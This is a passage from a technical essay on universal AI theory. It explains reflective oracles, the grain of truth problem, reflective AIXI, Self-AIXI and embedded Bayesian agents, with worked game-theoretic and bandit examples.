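Small classes can have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every policy in the class cooperates until some step $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Suppose again that mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best reply to an opponent who will first defect at step 10 is to defect from step 9, and this policy is also in the class. A player who is uncertain about the opponent's $t$ also has a best reply in the class, whatever the prior.

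The property disappears if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose a player has just defected and gives probability 0.2 to facing tit-for-tat and 0.8 to facing an opponent who will never cooperate again. Defecting forever is worth 10. Cooperating twice, then continuing to cooperate only if the opponent has returned to cooperation, is worth 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 11.88. No policy in the class does this after its own unprovoked defection.

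We could add the new policy, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why this starts a loop. Adding one player's best policy to the other player's hypotheses changes the other player's beliefs, and so its best policy. We then have to add that policy to the first player's hypotheses, which changes the first player's best policy again. We need a class that is a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best policies for beliefs over the policies in it.

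A diagonal argument shows that two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other perfectly and reply optimally, even in a game as simple as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 would therefore have to show the same side as player 2, while player 2 would have to show the opposite side from player 1, and no pair of choices satisfies both requirements. If the programs try to predict each other by simulation, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever makes a choice.

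### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with a hypothetical oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query is a question about whether a machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ may toss coins and query the same oracle, even about $T$ itself.

Write $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes, and $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1. For machines that output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if

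$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the machine would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, making $q = 1$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, making $q = 0$. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the definition allows any answer.

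The random answer can be biased. If the same machine queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7.

The definition also leaves some of the oracle's answers open when a machine may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7, but it may answer either way in between. Those answers effectively divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, and a binary search over thresholds yields a complete probability distribution. In environments completed this way, no probability is missing, so every action is followed by another percept. A modeler who wants the agent to consider death must therefore represent it as an absorbing state.

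Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point argument that doesn't construct one. Leike and colleagues then proved that a program can approach one in the limit:

1. List all possible queries in order.
2. At level $k$, choose tentative answers to the first $k$ queries, each a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the machines in these queries for $k$ steps, and reject the answers if they already conflict with the machines' outputs.
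4. Refine the remaining answers at level $k+1$, changing each by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no refinement passes the test, go back and try others.

A reflective oracle exists, so at least one sequence of refinements never fails. Each level has finitely many options, so the search eventually settles on answers for that level. Nobody can tell when it has settled, so the oracle is limit computable but not computable.

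A reflective oracle can't decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that machine, and then reliably do the opposite. The machine in the example above doesn't cause a contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not the answer's probability.

### Bayesian agents that fit inside their own class

We can let the class contain every environment that a probabilistic machine can run with a given reflective oracle. For every lower semicomputable prior, the completed Bayes mixture belongs to this class, and a machine with the same oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. An environment that contains other agents that follow such policies is therefore in the class, and on-policy value convergence applies to it.

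The agent can choose between two actions with a single query. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\text{L}) - V(\text{R}) + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. On the original two-lever machine with one press left, the probability is (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent presses L. If the actions have equal value, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

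Unlike AIXI, this agent doesn't have to detect ties, so its exactly optimal policy is limit computable if the reflective oracle is. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong and perhaps underappreciated advantage of reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI built on this class.

### What the agents achieve in games

When several agents interact, each faces an environment that combines the game with the other agents' policies. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could gain more than ε by switching, given the policies of the others. What reflective agents achieve depends on what they know beforehand:

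| What each player knows | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and all policies | Optimally | An exact equilibrium exists, even after histories that never occur |
| The game only | Bayes-optimally | Play in repeated games becomes similar to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Bayes-optimally | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither | By Thompson sampling | Each policy is an ε-best response with probability approaching 1 |

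The second row uses Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It requires an infinitely repeated game in which players know their own payoffs and see one another's actions. Leike and colleagues stated that their class met the conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies, and they supply both. They also show that players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, such players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. (The LessWrong post *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* lists a small correction to the 2025 paper: the proof of Theorem 45 should not say "with O-access".)

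The third row shows that a grain of truth isn't enough if the game is unknown. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time, although it would win every round by always showing heads. Dogmatic priors can keep both players following these policies, because each expects zero reward forever after any deviation.

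Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it keeps exploring. But its guarantee covers only the histories that occur, and a player in a trap can satisfy it while receiving no reward. The Alignment Forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* describes reflective oracles as significant progress but notes that Thompson sampling sacrifices many effective horizons before it converges. It suggests looking for tamer forms of exploration.

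John Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorems do not apply to the reflective class, though they seemed to rule out results like these. They assume that for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always takes an action to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for the $t$-th machine's action and takes the opposite one. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore eventually takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

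Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. Players in matching pennies randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same value to them, and a small random change to the payoffs almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the values tie exactly. This resolves the contradiction but makes the equilibrium depend on very fine adjustments by the oracle.

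All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind, and find it more natural when an agent predicts itself.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this search with a prediction of what the agent will do. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a Bayes mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, and it repeats four steps:

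1. Predict its own future actions with $\zeta$, which weights each policy by how well it has predicted the agent's actions so far.
2. For each possible action $a$, estimate the value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ of taking $a$ now and behaving as $\zeta$ predicts from then on.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate.
4. Update the weights of the environments with the new percept, and the weights of the policies with the new action.

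The third step makes the agent slightly better than it predicted, and the fourth lets it predict the improved behavior next time. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likens this to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent gradually refines its value estimates from experience. (Wyeth and colleagues note that one formula for $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ in the 2023 paper doesn't update the policy weights on the action under consideration, and is probably not the intended definition.)

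To see how this works, take the machine on which the first press of R raises L's payout probability from 0.7 to 0.95, while R always pays with probability 0.4. Suppose the machine resets after every three presses and the agent knows this. The value of its first press depends on how likely it thinks it is to press L at each later step:

| Predicted chance of pressing L later | Value of L first | Value of R first |
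|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.30 |

An agent that expects to press at random later would gain little from a better L, so it starts with L. It also chooses L at the next two presses, and its self-model updates on these choices. Once the predicted chance of pressing L later exceeds about 0.70, the agent starts with R, which is optimal.

The main theorem is that in every environment in the class, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's value goes to zero, with both values measured in the mixture $\xi$ from Self-AIXI's own history. The proof first shows that $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent. Taking the best action then gains almost nothing over the predicted behavior, and a policy that no one-step change can improve should be nearly optimal.

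That last step needs an assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". Consider the gap between the optimal value and the value of the predicted behavior. On average, the action that leads to the largest expected gap may lead to one at most $1+\alpha$ times as large as the agent's own actions do, where $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. If the possible one-step gain is below $\beta$, the overall gap is then below

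$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about $18\beta$.

Otherwise, an agent can predict its actual behavior perfectly and still lose reward. In the three-press machine, suppose the agent correctly predicts that it will keep pressing L after starting with L, but believes that it would press at random after starting with R. It values L at 2.10 and R at 1.75, so it always starts with L, never finds out what it would do after R, and loses 0.20 in every round.

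Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

The theorem also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be in its policy class. Catt and colleagues suggest adding it, but this could change the mixture and therefore the policy. This circularity is what makes the grain of truth problem hard. Wyeth and colleagues meet this requirement by using a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains the policy.

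Even if all the assumptions hold, Self-AIXI only comes to perform as well as AIXI, so it can also suffer from a dogmatic prior and explore too little. Under the conditions of a separate theorem, it learns to act optimally in classes of environments where this is possible, but Catt and colleagues haven't found an interesting class that meets all of those conditions.

In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three of five environments and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can be an efficient substitute for search, but it doesn't test the theorem's assumptions.

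AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, replaces both mixtures with one mixture over predictors of its future return. That return depends on the agent's later actions, so a correct predictor must still implicitly describe the agent's policy.

### Agents that predict a whole universe

Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and its environment as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead gives the agent a mixture over "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent's actions can then be evidence about other agents.

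A constructed prisoner's dilemma shows how this can lead to cooperation. With the same payoffs as before, an agent gives probability 0.2 to universes where the other player always makes the same choice, and 0.8 to universes where the other player tosses a coin. All these universes consider the agent equally likely to cooperate or defect. The agent considers only the current round and conditions on its own action:

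| Rounds so far, all with matching choices | Weight of a matching player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Two copies of this agent defect twice and then cooperate. From then on each gets 3 per round, compared with 1 for two copies of an agent that treats the choices as independent. If the other player is a stranger who always defects, the agent cooperates in the third round and gets 0 instead of 1. This mismatch rules out the universes with a matching player, and the agent defects from then on.

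The paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. An embedded equilibrium instead takes the true similarities between agents into account. If the grain of truth condition holds, embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They approach embedded equilibria only under additional conditions.

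Suppose two copies of an agent each assign probability 0.2 to the other player making the same move as they do and 0.8 to it always defecting. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6 and defecting has a payoff of 1, so both defect. Both hypotheses predicted the other player's defection, so the weights never change and the copies defect forever. Each copy's policy is a best response to its beliefs, but mutual cooperation would give each copy 3.

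To satisfy the grain of truth condition, the paper introduces the reflective universal inductor, a predictor for universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists. It presents the inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles. An existence proof alone does not provide a program for approximating the predictor.

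The paper also proves that a simplicity prior always creates some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A description of a universe with two copies of the agent can reuse those bits, while a description with a particular unrelated agent of the same length may need about 1,000 more. So the copy has far more prior weight than any one unrelated agent. But there are $2^{1000}$ programs of that length, so this doesn't mean that the other player is probably a copy.

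### What remains of the original interface

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and embedded Bayesian agents differ in what they predict, but all three still take turns with the world, sending actions and receiving percepts through a fixed channel:

| Agent | What it predicts | Are its own actions evidence about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts | No |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, independently | No |
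| Embedded Bayesian agent | Percepts and its own actions, jointly | Yes |

A reflective oracle makes the problem realizable, but it doesn't help an agent take account of policy-dependence. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor queries the oracle about whether reflective AIXI's program will probably take one box, and fills the opaque box if the answer is yes. This environment is in the agent's class, and it formally satisfies policy-independence because it refers to a fixed program and not to whatever policy the agent follows. But when the agent compares its actions, it treats the contents of the box as fixed, so taking both boxes always looks better by \$1,000. The oracle therefore answers no, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets \$1,000 despite having a correct model of the predictor.

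Orseau and Ring abandon the fixed channel in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the paper proposes several degrees of embedding an agent in the universe's computation. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. That machine can then read the agent's code, alter its memory or erase it, all of which the standard interface rules out.

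Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. If an agent is a pattern of 100 bits, a designer could in principle rank all $2^{100}$ starting patterns by the futures they lead to. But after the first step, other parts of the universe may have changed those bits, and the model doesn't specify which later bits still count as the agent or which changes count as its actions. On-policy value convergence can't be stated without a policy and a history of percepts.

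Reflective AIXI keeps enough structure for such theorems, but it assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this its main limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.
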